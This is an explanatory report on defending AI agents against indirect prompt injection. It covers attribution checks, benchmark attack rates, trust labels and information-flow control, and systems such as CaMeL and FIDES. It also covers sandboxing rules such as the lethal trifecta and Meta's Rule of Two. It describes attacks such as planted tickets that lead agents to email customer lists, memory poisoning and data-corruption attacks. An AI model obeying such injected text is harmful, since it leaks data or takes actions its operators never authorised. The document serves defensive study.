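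Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, and no one can remove exactly the steering part of a text. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison by running the agent twice. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's tickets and save the summary in a shared folder, but one ticket makes it try to email the customer list to a stranger. AttriGuard handles the email in four steps:

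1. It holds the email before anything leaves the system.
2. Another language model rewrites the tickets, turning code-like fields into sentences and commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. A second run of the agent gets the user's request, the rewritten tickets and an exact record of the first run's earlier actions. Without this record, small harmless differences between the runs would add up and look like signs of an attack.
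4. AttriGuard compares the proposed calls. The second run saves the summary but sends no email, so AttriGuard blocks the email and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The two calls can differ in wording, since a model rarely writes the same summary twice. If both runs use the same tool with different details, a language model checks whether the first call still fits the user's request. Requiring an exact match lowered task completion from 71 to 65 percent in a test on GPT-4.1-mini.

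AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking. Letting the agent work from that text alone would be simpler and would save the second run, but rewriting loses details that the agent needs, and this version completed just 62 percent of tasks.

AttriGuard reduced the success rate of all four fixed attacks to zero on all four main models. Without it, attacks on some of those models succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in certain groups of tasks. With it, task completion without an attack rose from 58 to 67 percent on Gemini and fell from 60 to 54 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. The drop on Llama came mostly from travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. AttriGuard checks every call, so it has more chances to block a legitimate one in a long task.

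The second run roughly doubles the agent's token use and roughly triples the running time. The average task went from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. The delay would hardly matter for the morning agent, which runs while its readers are asleep, but the extra tokens would noticeably increase the firm's bill.

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked, could see its responses and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini (6.6 percent) and 6 on Llama (9.8 percent). Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes. Defences that look strong on fixed tests have done much worse against adaptive attackers. For the other defences that He and colleagues tested this way, the attack success rate rose from at most 5 percent to between 25 and 82 percent.

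AttriGuard's lead is large, but its developers also ran the attack, and another team might find weaknesses they missed. With only 61 cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high. The adaptive test also used a stricter setting than the main experiments, so one configuration may not provide both the robustness and the task completion reported above.

AttriGuard is less suited to feed pipelines than these results suggest. He and colleagues excluded cases in which the user hands a decision over to outside text, such as by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that a stranger can edit. They also excluded attacks that only change what the agent writes. These made up only 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, but they match much of what the morning agent does. Its standing task is to deal with whatever came in overnight, so a ticket that asks it to open another ticket appears to have the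 firm's approval. An attack that only adds a misleading line to the digest involves no suspicious tool call.

The few successful attacks on AttriGuard came close to this boundary. All tried to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for research on the user's request. Operators can reduce the problem by writing narrower standing instructions. AttriGuard can compare a tool call with "Open a ticket if a customer reports that the website is down", but "handle the inbox" gives it almost nothing to compare against.

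False statements would usually pass the check too. The rewritten version of a false report about a supplier's bankruptcy still reports the bankruptcy, so the agent would respond the same way in both runs.

### How current models do

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 181 indirect prompt injection tasks. The models ran as OpenClaw agents, with working tools for email, files, web pages, chat, calendars, social media and simulated bank accounts. Each task combined a harmless user request with a planted instruction to do something damaging. The tests used three fixed attack templates, and the attacker could not retry or adapt. The table shows how often nine of the models caused harm under the least and most effective templates for each model.

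| Model | Least effective template | Most effective template |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| GLM-5 | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.6% | 24.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.1% | 26.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.4% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.2% | 39.2% |

The choice of template greatly affected the results for some models. Qwen3.5-397B would have appeared as safe as Claude Opus 4.6 if tested with the wrong one. The software around the model also affected the results. Across a broader set of attacks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 59 in OpenClaw and 44 in another agent framework.

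Claude Opus 4.6 graded every run, including its own, which could have biased the ranking in which it came first. However, the grader had the test environment's record of which files and accounts had changed, as well as the agent's own report.

Models often avoided harm without any sign of having detected an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the attack in only 3 to 11 percent of tasks. Li and colleagues call this "silent obedience" and expect such models to fail when the attack changes. Their judgement may be too harsh, because a model can be right to ignore an irrelevant sentence without comment. Without a warning, though, the operator of an unattended agent would never learn that someone had tried to hijack it.

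A model that rarely obeys instructions in incoming text can still be vulnerable to malicious content in an agent's memory. GPT-5.4 almost never obeyed an instruction planted in an email or file, but it caused harm in 38.5 percent of tasks when the malicious content was already in its memory. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.8 percent.

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cover prompt injection in the most detail. They include results on the security company Gray Swan's tests, which outsiders can use to compare models from different companies. The table combines data from these cards with news coverage and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card.

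| Model and test | Attack success rate | Could the attacker retry? | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 1.4% of attempts | Yes, 100 attempts per scenario | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | Yes, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% and 78.6% | Yes, after 1 and 200 attempts | Unclear |
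| Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan | 4.8% | Yes, after 100 attempts | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 2.0% | Yes, after 15 attempts | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 0% of 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear |

An attacker can retry by working through a prepared list of 100 texts, or adapt by studying each failure before writing the next text. Readers can't tell from the number of attempts alone which of these a test allowed.

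Opus 4.6's results vary widely with the test. Li and colleagues found that the model almost never caused harm. But VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards. The most relevant result for an operator is the one closest to the agent's own work, and a pipeline that reads mail is closer to Li and colleagues' tasks than to computer use or restricted coding.

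Newer models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. In Gray Swan's test in late 2025, repeated attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63 percent of cases, and rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By April 2026 the rate for Mythos Preview after 100 attempts was 4.8 percent, while rates for some Gemini models still reached 75.6 percent. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection test.

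The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a perfect score for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That is too few to call the problem solved, because a model that failed in 2 percent of such scenarios would still have about a 7 percent chance of passing all of them (0.98¹²⁹). On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 failed 2 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

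Safeguards outside the model account for part of the progress. For Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for the model alone, 7.6 percent with its original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. These rates are per attempt by an adaptive attacker, who had 100 attempts in each scenario, so the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt would be higher.

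Other companies disclose much less. VentureBeat compared companies' documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, for "connectors" to outside services. That test used known attacks, and the card gave no results for repeated attempts. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. But VentureBeat's headline was about Anthropic, whose browser agent had a 31 percent hijack rate before safeguards engaged. Companies that publish no results avoid such headlines, which may help explain why so few publish them.

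All three companies have since released newer models, so the figures above may overstate the risk from the best models on sale in December 2026. But many firms run older or cheaper models.

### Small rates and many attempts

A pipeline reads so much text that even a very low failure rate can matter. For example, if each hostile item independently has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

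Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7 percent failure rate on Gray Swan's test would have grown to 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 34 and 63 percent. Evidently, some cases resisted repeated attacks while others failed early. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the risk from one attacker repeating similar attempts against the same agent. It may be more accurate for 200 strangers writing different texts about different subjects.

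The chance of at least one success can also understate how much a defence helps. If the success rate per item fell from 5 to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 200 items would fall only from nearly 100 to 63 percent, but the expected number of successes would fall from ten to one. The expected number is more useful for an agent that can write misleading summaries, because ten bad summaries do more damage than one. The chance of at least one success matters more for an agent that can publish software or empty a database, because one success may be all the attacker needs.

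### Fewer attacks at a higher cost

Filters and training are therefore still worth having. If a filter stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance of at least one success in the illustration would fall from 63 to about 10 percent. This assumes that the filter doesn't miss the same attacks as the model, which may be optimistic, because an injection that reads like routine office business can be hard for both to detect.

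Most injected instructions on the web are also crude copies of one another, and filters and trained models do well against familiar texts. To get past them, an attacker has to spend time preparing something new, and each failed attempt may leave a trace the operator can find. The attacker in He and colleagues' adaptive test knew the user's task and could watch the defence respond, advantages that a stranger writing to the morning agent would lack. This difference is smaller for commercial products, because an attacker can buy the same assistant as the victim and practise on it in private.

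Choosing a better model seems to help more than adding a filter to a weak one. Li and colleagues tested three add-on defences on five open-weight models. Two generally raised a model's overall score by about 2 to 8 points, and the third made little difference on average. The highest score with a defence was 64, compared with 84 for Claude Opus 4.6 without one. One defence cut GLM-5's rate of harm under one injection template from 9.4 to 5.0 percent, but it also reduced the model's task completion rate from 96 to 85 percent.

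Operators can make false alarms less harmful by responding to them less drastically. When the filter flags an email, the firm's software could leave it out of the model's input and add a line to the digest with the sender's name and a link to the message. An employee could then check each false alarm in a few seconds, and the firm would not miss a customer's email.

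## Provenance: recording where text came from and what it may influence

Naming a suspicious email's sender in the digest helps only if the name is right, and anyone can type a false one into the From line. Mail servers detect many forgeries with DKIM, in which the sending domain's server signs each message with a secret key and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the message came from a server with that domain's key and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The DMARC standard adds a check that the authenticated domain matches the one in the From line.

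These checks identify a domain but don't show that the message is trustworthy. A criminal can register a domain that resembles a supplier's and sign mail from it correctly. Someone with an employee's stolen password can send correctly signed mail from the firm's own domain. An honest sender can also pass on hostile text. For example, a customer who forwards a phishing email to ask whether it is genuine sends the criminal's text with a valid signature from the customer's mail provider.

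Some publishers of threat intelligence sign their feeds, and others let only registered members read or post. The signature shows which publisher issued a report, and the login shows which account posted it, but neither shows that anyone checked the claims. A publisher that combines other feeds may sign text by authors it has never dealt with. Even an accurate report on prompt injection may quote a real injection.

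Authentication still gives software some information it can rely on. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that a designer could treat an email's sender address as trusted if the mail server enforces DMARC, and could do the same with some system-generated timestamps, while the body can remain untrusted.

### Marks inside the prompt

The simplest way to use this information is to pass it to the model. Many builders put delimiters, such as tags, around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. In 2024, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed "spotlighting", which alters the outside text itself, for instance by adding a mark throughout it. This reminds the model of the text's origin at every point instead of only at the edges.

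David C accepts that such marks make injection harder and that even simple tags can help. But the model has to interpret a mark as it does any other text, and the results are mixed. Tags and a warning made Pandey and Bhujang's log injections succeed less often, while Bronder's "unchecked" wrapper did not help. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models can mistake untrusted text for trusted metadata, such as the name of a message's author, so labels that exist only inside the prompt are unreliable.

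### Labels outside the model

A safer design uses ordinary software to keep a record of each item's provenance, meaning where the text came from and what has happened to it since. The software uses this record to give the item a trust label, which shows how far the agent may rely on it. No text in the prompt can change the label. Rules for such labels come from information-flow control, a field computer scientists developed in the 1970s to stop programs from leaking secrets.

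One rule governs how labels spread. An output takes the lowest trust of its inputs, so if a model produces z from x and y:

trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

If text is labeled only as trusted or untrusted, everything a model writes after reading one untrusted passage must be labeled untrusted, even if the model ignored the passage, because nobody can reliably tell which words affected its answer.

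Another rule governs actions. Suppose the agent wants to use a tool f with the details a₁ to aₙ, such as a recipient and a message. The software allows this only if:

trust(f) ≥ t₀ and trust(aᵢ) ≥ tᵢ for every i

Here trust(f) is the trust label of everything the model had read when it chose the tool, and the operator sets the minimum levels t₀ to tₙ. For sending email, the operator might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body.

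These rules can stop an action that looks normal. A command to delete a file is the same whether it came from the user or a web page, and only the label shows the difference. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, makes the general point that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if its content is harmless.

Labels can also protect secrets, by listing who may read each item. Anything the model derives from two items is open only to people on both lists:

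readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. An answer based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied on its own.

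A reader list limits what an injection can leak, but it doesn't prevent the injection. The software has to apply the list to every route by which data can leave, including the images and links in an answer. Microsoft suggests treating links as public channels unless the operator has approved the host. That exception is dangerous because data can also leak through an approved host, as it did in EchoLeak.

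An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in one conversation, so under these rules it can take no important action for the rest of the run after opening a stranger's email. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, try to keep the stranger's text out of that conversation.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in March 2025. The agent plans its work before it reads any outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with an agent that has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send Bob a message about a meeting:

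1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, finds the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages from the channel.
3. A quarantined reader, a model with no tools that returns only a value of a fixed form, extracts Bob's address from the messages.
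4. The interpreter stores the address together with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the details and their records, and then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step, because the program is already written. It could still make the reader return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the policy. The policy can block messages to an address taken from text that anyone in the channel could write, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address, because that came from the same channel.

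*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured this drawback by running CaMeL on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. Some runs under attack never finished, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
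| MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

On these figures, the policies don't seem worthwhile, since they reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 1 percent of the time without them. Planning in advance had already stopped most attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that a program written for the user's task would never include.

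Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL against attacks that corrupt the data an agent works with instead of giving it new instructions. The policies mattered much more against these attacks. On GPT-5.2, the attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time with no added defence and 25.0 percent with CaMeL's separate models but no policies. The normal policies reduced the rate only to 23.1 percent, because a programming error dropped the untrusted label when the reader extracted a value. The strictest setting stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent when undefended.

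Without any added defence, the same model obeyed ordinary planted instructions in only 0.2 percent of cases, so an operator who worries only about familiar injections would gain little from strict labels on a model like this one. The stronger reasons to use strict labels despite their drawbacks are attacks that no model has seen in training and false values that the agent uses while doing what its user asked.

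Estimates vary on how much these defenses reduce task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that CaMeL gave much better security than spotlighting with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues report a drop of up to 30 percent for CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks, CaMeL with policies completed 7. A system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which builds similar rules into a programming language, completed 15 without policies and 8 with them. Its developers noted that many of the tasks need a data flow that no secure policy would allow, so part of the loss would remain even with perfect software.

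Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs, so a secret can leak through the branch it skips, a weakness computer scientists described in the 1970s. CaMeL also doesn't track the code that retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one bit of it, and enough retries could reveal all of it. Both gaps matter more for leaks of confidential data than for control of the agent, but they show that labels can be wrong even when ordinary software maintains them.

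### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data labeled less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted.

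This is enough for a task such as forwarding three emails to a colleague, but other tasks depend on what the emails contain. For example, an agent may need to add a meeting to the calendar only if someone has asked for one. The planning model first uses a quarantined reader to check for a request and return yes or no. It reads that answer and, if it is yes, uses the reader again to extract the date, time and participants into another variable. FIDES then passes the variable to the calendar tool without showing the planning model any of the emails' text.

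The answer to the first question is still untrusted, because a stranger's email determined it. But a yes or no carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction. FIDES therefore includes each value's type in its label, so the operator can let the agent act on a yes or no from untrusted text but not on free text from the same source. The attacker can still cause an unwanted calendar entry or prevent a wanted one, but can't make the agent carry out a bank transfer instead.

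The table shows Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They ran FIDES without enforcing types, because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed them. The last column leaves out cases that AgentDojo's software had wrongly counted as successful attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
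| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

On average across the four areas, the checks reduced the ordinary agent's task completion from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50 percent. FIDES did worse only on travel, where the policies let many tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but some failures were intentional because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies exist to prevent.

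Hiding the text was not enough by itself. With the policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, about as many as against a much simpler defence that removed unneeded tools at the start of each task. The planning model could still read the hidden text in a variable and then continue the task as usual.

The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where every attack would arrive, whereas a firm has to guess. They also left out attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything. Those attacks may matter most for an agent whose main product is a digest.

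### Fewer approvals and proven rules

An agent with labels can ask a person to approve an action that breaks a policy, instead of giving up. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual tests are unfair to such agents, because they count a task as failed if the labelled agent would need approval but let the undefended agent act freely. In practice, many commercial agents ask before every important action. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks each agent could finish without help, and how many approvals it needed across all the tasks it completed. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model what the labels and policies are, so that it can look for a permitted way to do the job. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini.

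| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Ordinary, asks only when a policy fails | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

The first column matters more for a feed pipeline because the morning agent runs before the staff arrive, and a task that needs approval has to wait for them.

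PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole item, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time but is riskier, because the user also approves anything in the email they failed to notice. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would always stop a harmful action and left the design of the approval screen for later work.

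Other successors try to make the rules more reliable. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used computer-checked proofs to show that its labels keep untrusted data away from protected actions unless the program explicitly endorses the data. Their agent, RANDORI, completed 36 of 48 banking runs on GPT-5.2 with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

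RANDORI's advantage comes partly from looser rules. Its planning model may endorse untrusted data that a task needs, but only in the plan, before any outside text arrives. Without this option, one model's task completion rate fell from 75 to 62.5 percent. RANDORI also applies only some of CaMeL's policies, and the test covered only 16 banking tasks.

CaMeLoT, from September 2026, checks a CaMeL plan before any of it runs. Suppose a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team approves. Nikolaou and colleagues write such a rule as:

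Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

If a plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, after the rest of the investigation has run. CaMeLoT instead translates the plan into a set of possible states and searches every path through them. When it finds a path that breaks the rule, it sends that path to the planning model as an example of what to repair. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

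The survey lists two more systems from 2026 that track influence in finer detail. NeuroTaint follows it through models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry records whether untrusted sources affected the sensitive details of a tool call.

### Labels in products

Developers can already try some of this. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES had become an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental labels for GitHub's connector and command-line assistant.

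Agent Framework treats data as trusted and public if it comes from a tool that the developer forgot to label. One forgotten feed would therefore let strangers' text through as trusted, and tests of ordinary tasks would not reveal the mistake. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That default seems clearly better for an agent that reads feeds, because a forgotten label would then block an action, and somebody would notice.

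GitHub's connector labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is easy to automate, but a private system can contain text written by outsiders. A label based on location would have marked the hostile Jira ticket in Zenity's demonstration as trusted, although its text came from a support email. Software that copies text from one system to another has to copy the label too.

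Agents that start on a trigger have a related weakness. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, which is reasonable when a person types it. In Cline's triage agent, the request included the issue's title, which a stranger had written. If the developers had added labels but left the title in the prompt, the software would have treated the attacker's text as the maintainers' instruction. Copilot Studio's triggers can create the same problem. A safe pipeline would start the agent with a fixed request such as "process ticket 4127" and fetch the ticket's text separately, with an untrusted label.

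### One anonymous ticket among forty items

Suppose the morning agent collects 40 items. The firm trusts the sources of 39, such as its own monitoring system and authenticated mail from staff, but the other is an anonymous support ticket. If one model reads all 40 and writes the digest, the whole digest is untrusted. The agent then can't tell the web team about the broken login page, even though the monitoring system reported it. If each item had an independent 5 percent chance of being untrusted, the digest would be untrusted on 87 percent of mornings (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

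Labeling each item solves much of this problem if the firm also processes the items separately. A fresh run of the model handles each one, and ordinary software puts the 40 results in order. Only the summary of the anonymous ticket is then untrusted. The monitoring alert keeps its trusted label and can lead to a ticket for the web team. If a model then reads all 40 summaries to write an opening paragraph, that paragraph is untrusted again. People can still read it, but the agent shouldn't act on it.

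Typed fields let the agent do something useful with the anonymous ticket as well. The firm could divide the ticket into these fields:

| Field | Who or what supplies it | Possible values | May the agent act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket number and time | The ticket system | Set by the system | Yes |
| Kind of problem | Quarantined reader | One of eight categories | Yes, within limits |
| Urgent | Quarantined reader | Yes or no | Yes, within limits |
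| Description | Quarantined reader | Any text | No, the digest shows it as an unconfirmed claim |

The two fields that the reader fills in and the agent may act on have 8 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, or four bits of information. The firm can decide in advance what the agent should do for each one, and none of them sends the customer list to a stranger. An attacker could write a ticket that produces the most disruptive combination, perhaps an urgent website fault, and so create an unnecessary ticket for the web team. Any customer could do the same by lying on the form.

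The limits in the table are needed because small effects add up. Someone who files 100 hostile tickets could cause 100 false alarms, so the firm might allow only one automatic ticket per kind of problem each morning. Fixed categories make this easier because software can count them without a model. They also help the firm spot some patterns it would otherwise miss by processing items separately. If nine customers report a login fault, for example, ordinary code can group the reports.

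The assumption that 39 of the 40 items are trustworthy is generous, because on a real morning most of them would come from outside the firm. Individual labels would then allow fewer actions, but separate runs would still prevent one stranger's ticket from changing the summary of another customer's complaint. This requires 40 short runs of the model instead of one long one, and each run has to repeat the firm's instructions.

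The labels also have to stay with the text after the digest is finished. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. Combining two pieces merges their lists:

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

With such lists, the firm could see that its three internal documents about lost card numbers all came from one customer's ticket, and count them as one source when looking for corroboration. If the lists recorded individual messages as well as people, then after an attack on an agent's memory the operator could delete only the notes that depend on the hostile email, instead of everything the agent had written since that email arrived. The lists would grow long, though, because each new note would inherit the names listed for every earlier note the agent had read.

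Every program that passes the text on has to preserve its labels. Microsoft sends them in a spare field of the Model Context Protocol, which older software can ignore without breaking. This makes adoption easier, but a label can disappear without an error message when the text passes through an older program.

### False statements from trusted sources

A trusted label means that the operator allows a source to influence the agent, but the source can still be wrong. If the false report of a supplier's bankruptcy comes from a trade newspaper that the firm trusts, it passes every check. This happens whether the newspaper made a mistake or an attacker took over its website, because the firm chose the label when it subscribed.

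Untrusted text can also cause a false result without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined reader return an empty summary. The planning model never sees the email, and the tool calls are the ones the user wanted, but the recipient gets the empty summary. An employee reading the morning digest could not tell this from a quiet night unless the software also listed how many items it had received.

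Garby and colleagues found a similar limit in the two attacks that succeeded against RANDORI. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had to follow the file to do the task, so labels could stop the payment only by forbidding all such tasks. Without endorsement, RANDORI did block the payment. They note that CaMeL and two other systems either failed in similar cases or excluded them, and regard such cases as a limit of the whole approach.

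An operator can narrow the problem by trusting each source only on certain subjects. A supplier's authenticated email might be enough to update a delivery date, while a change to its bank details would also need confirmation from the firm's finance staff. If the system lists who could have written each piece of text, ordinary software can enforce this rule by refusing any new account number that nobody in finance has entered. The supplier could still give a false delivery date, and the agent would put it in the digest with a trusted label.

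## Sandboxes and limits on what the agent may do

An operator can plan for cases where a filter misses a hostile email, the email's trust label is wrong and the model obeys it. The damage then depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that can only write a digest will write a bad one, while an agent with a finance login might pay a criminal. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls the possible extent of the damage the "blast radius" and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it, because the agent keeps all its abilities.

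There is good reason to expect that some injected instructions will get past an agent's defences. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that most were originally said to have attack success rates near zero. When the attacks were adapted to the defence, the success rate rose from 0 to 71 percent for PIGuard, from 5 to 96 percent for SecAlign and from 28 to 99 percent for spotlighting. A stranger emailing the agent would find such attacks harder, but a firm can't be sure that nobody will try.

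### The lethal trifecta

Willison (June 2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

Willison prefers limiting what an agent may do over filtering its input, because an attacker will look for whatever a filter misses. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. He usually recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out, since it can do most of its work without it. Software makers had fixed nearly all the data leaks he had collected, mostly this way.

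Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy for users to connect tools from different makers, and no single maker can fix the resulting combination. One GitHub connector created the danger by itself, because it could read public issues that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes that exposed the code.

### Meta's Rule of Two

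Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

A session here means one continuous context, so a new session starts without the old text. If a job needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision from a person or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot.

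| Properties kept | How Email-Bot works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic mail to new people |
| A and C | It works in a test environment without real data | Help with the real inbox |
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of strangers' mail |

An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. It can't safely regain that ability, because it has now read both the web pages and the files.

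The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers harmful actions such as deleting records or making payments. Cline's triage agent, for example, had little private data to steal, but the release job that shared its cache would count as a sensitive system under the Rule of Two.

### What the two rules leave out

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but soon noticed that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading strangers' text) and C (being able to change things) as "safe", although such an agent may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters, so an agent without B could act only in places such as a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

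Ayzenberg answers the objection by making B very broad. The morning agent's ticket system matters to the firm, so it falls under B, and the agent couldn't open real tickets unsupervised while reading strangers' mail. This makes the rule much stricter for a feed pipeline than "choose two" suggests, because untrusted text is already one of the two and nearly every useful action involves both of the others.

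Applying the rule to each session separately leaves another gap. Suppose an agent reads strangers' mail on Monday and saves a note. On Tuesday it has private data and can send messages, but it reads only its own notes. Each session has only two of the three properties, but the note can still carry a stranger's text into Tuesday's session. The same can happen when one agent reads another's digest. Operators therefore need to apply the rule across all sessions and agents that share stored text, or keep the notes labeled as untrusted.

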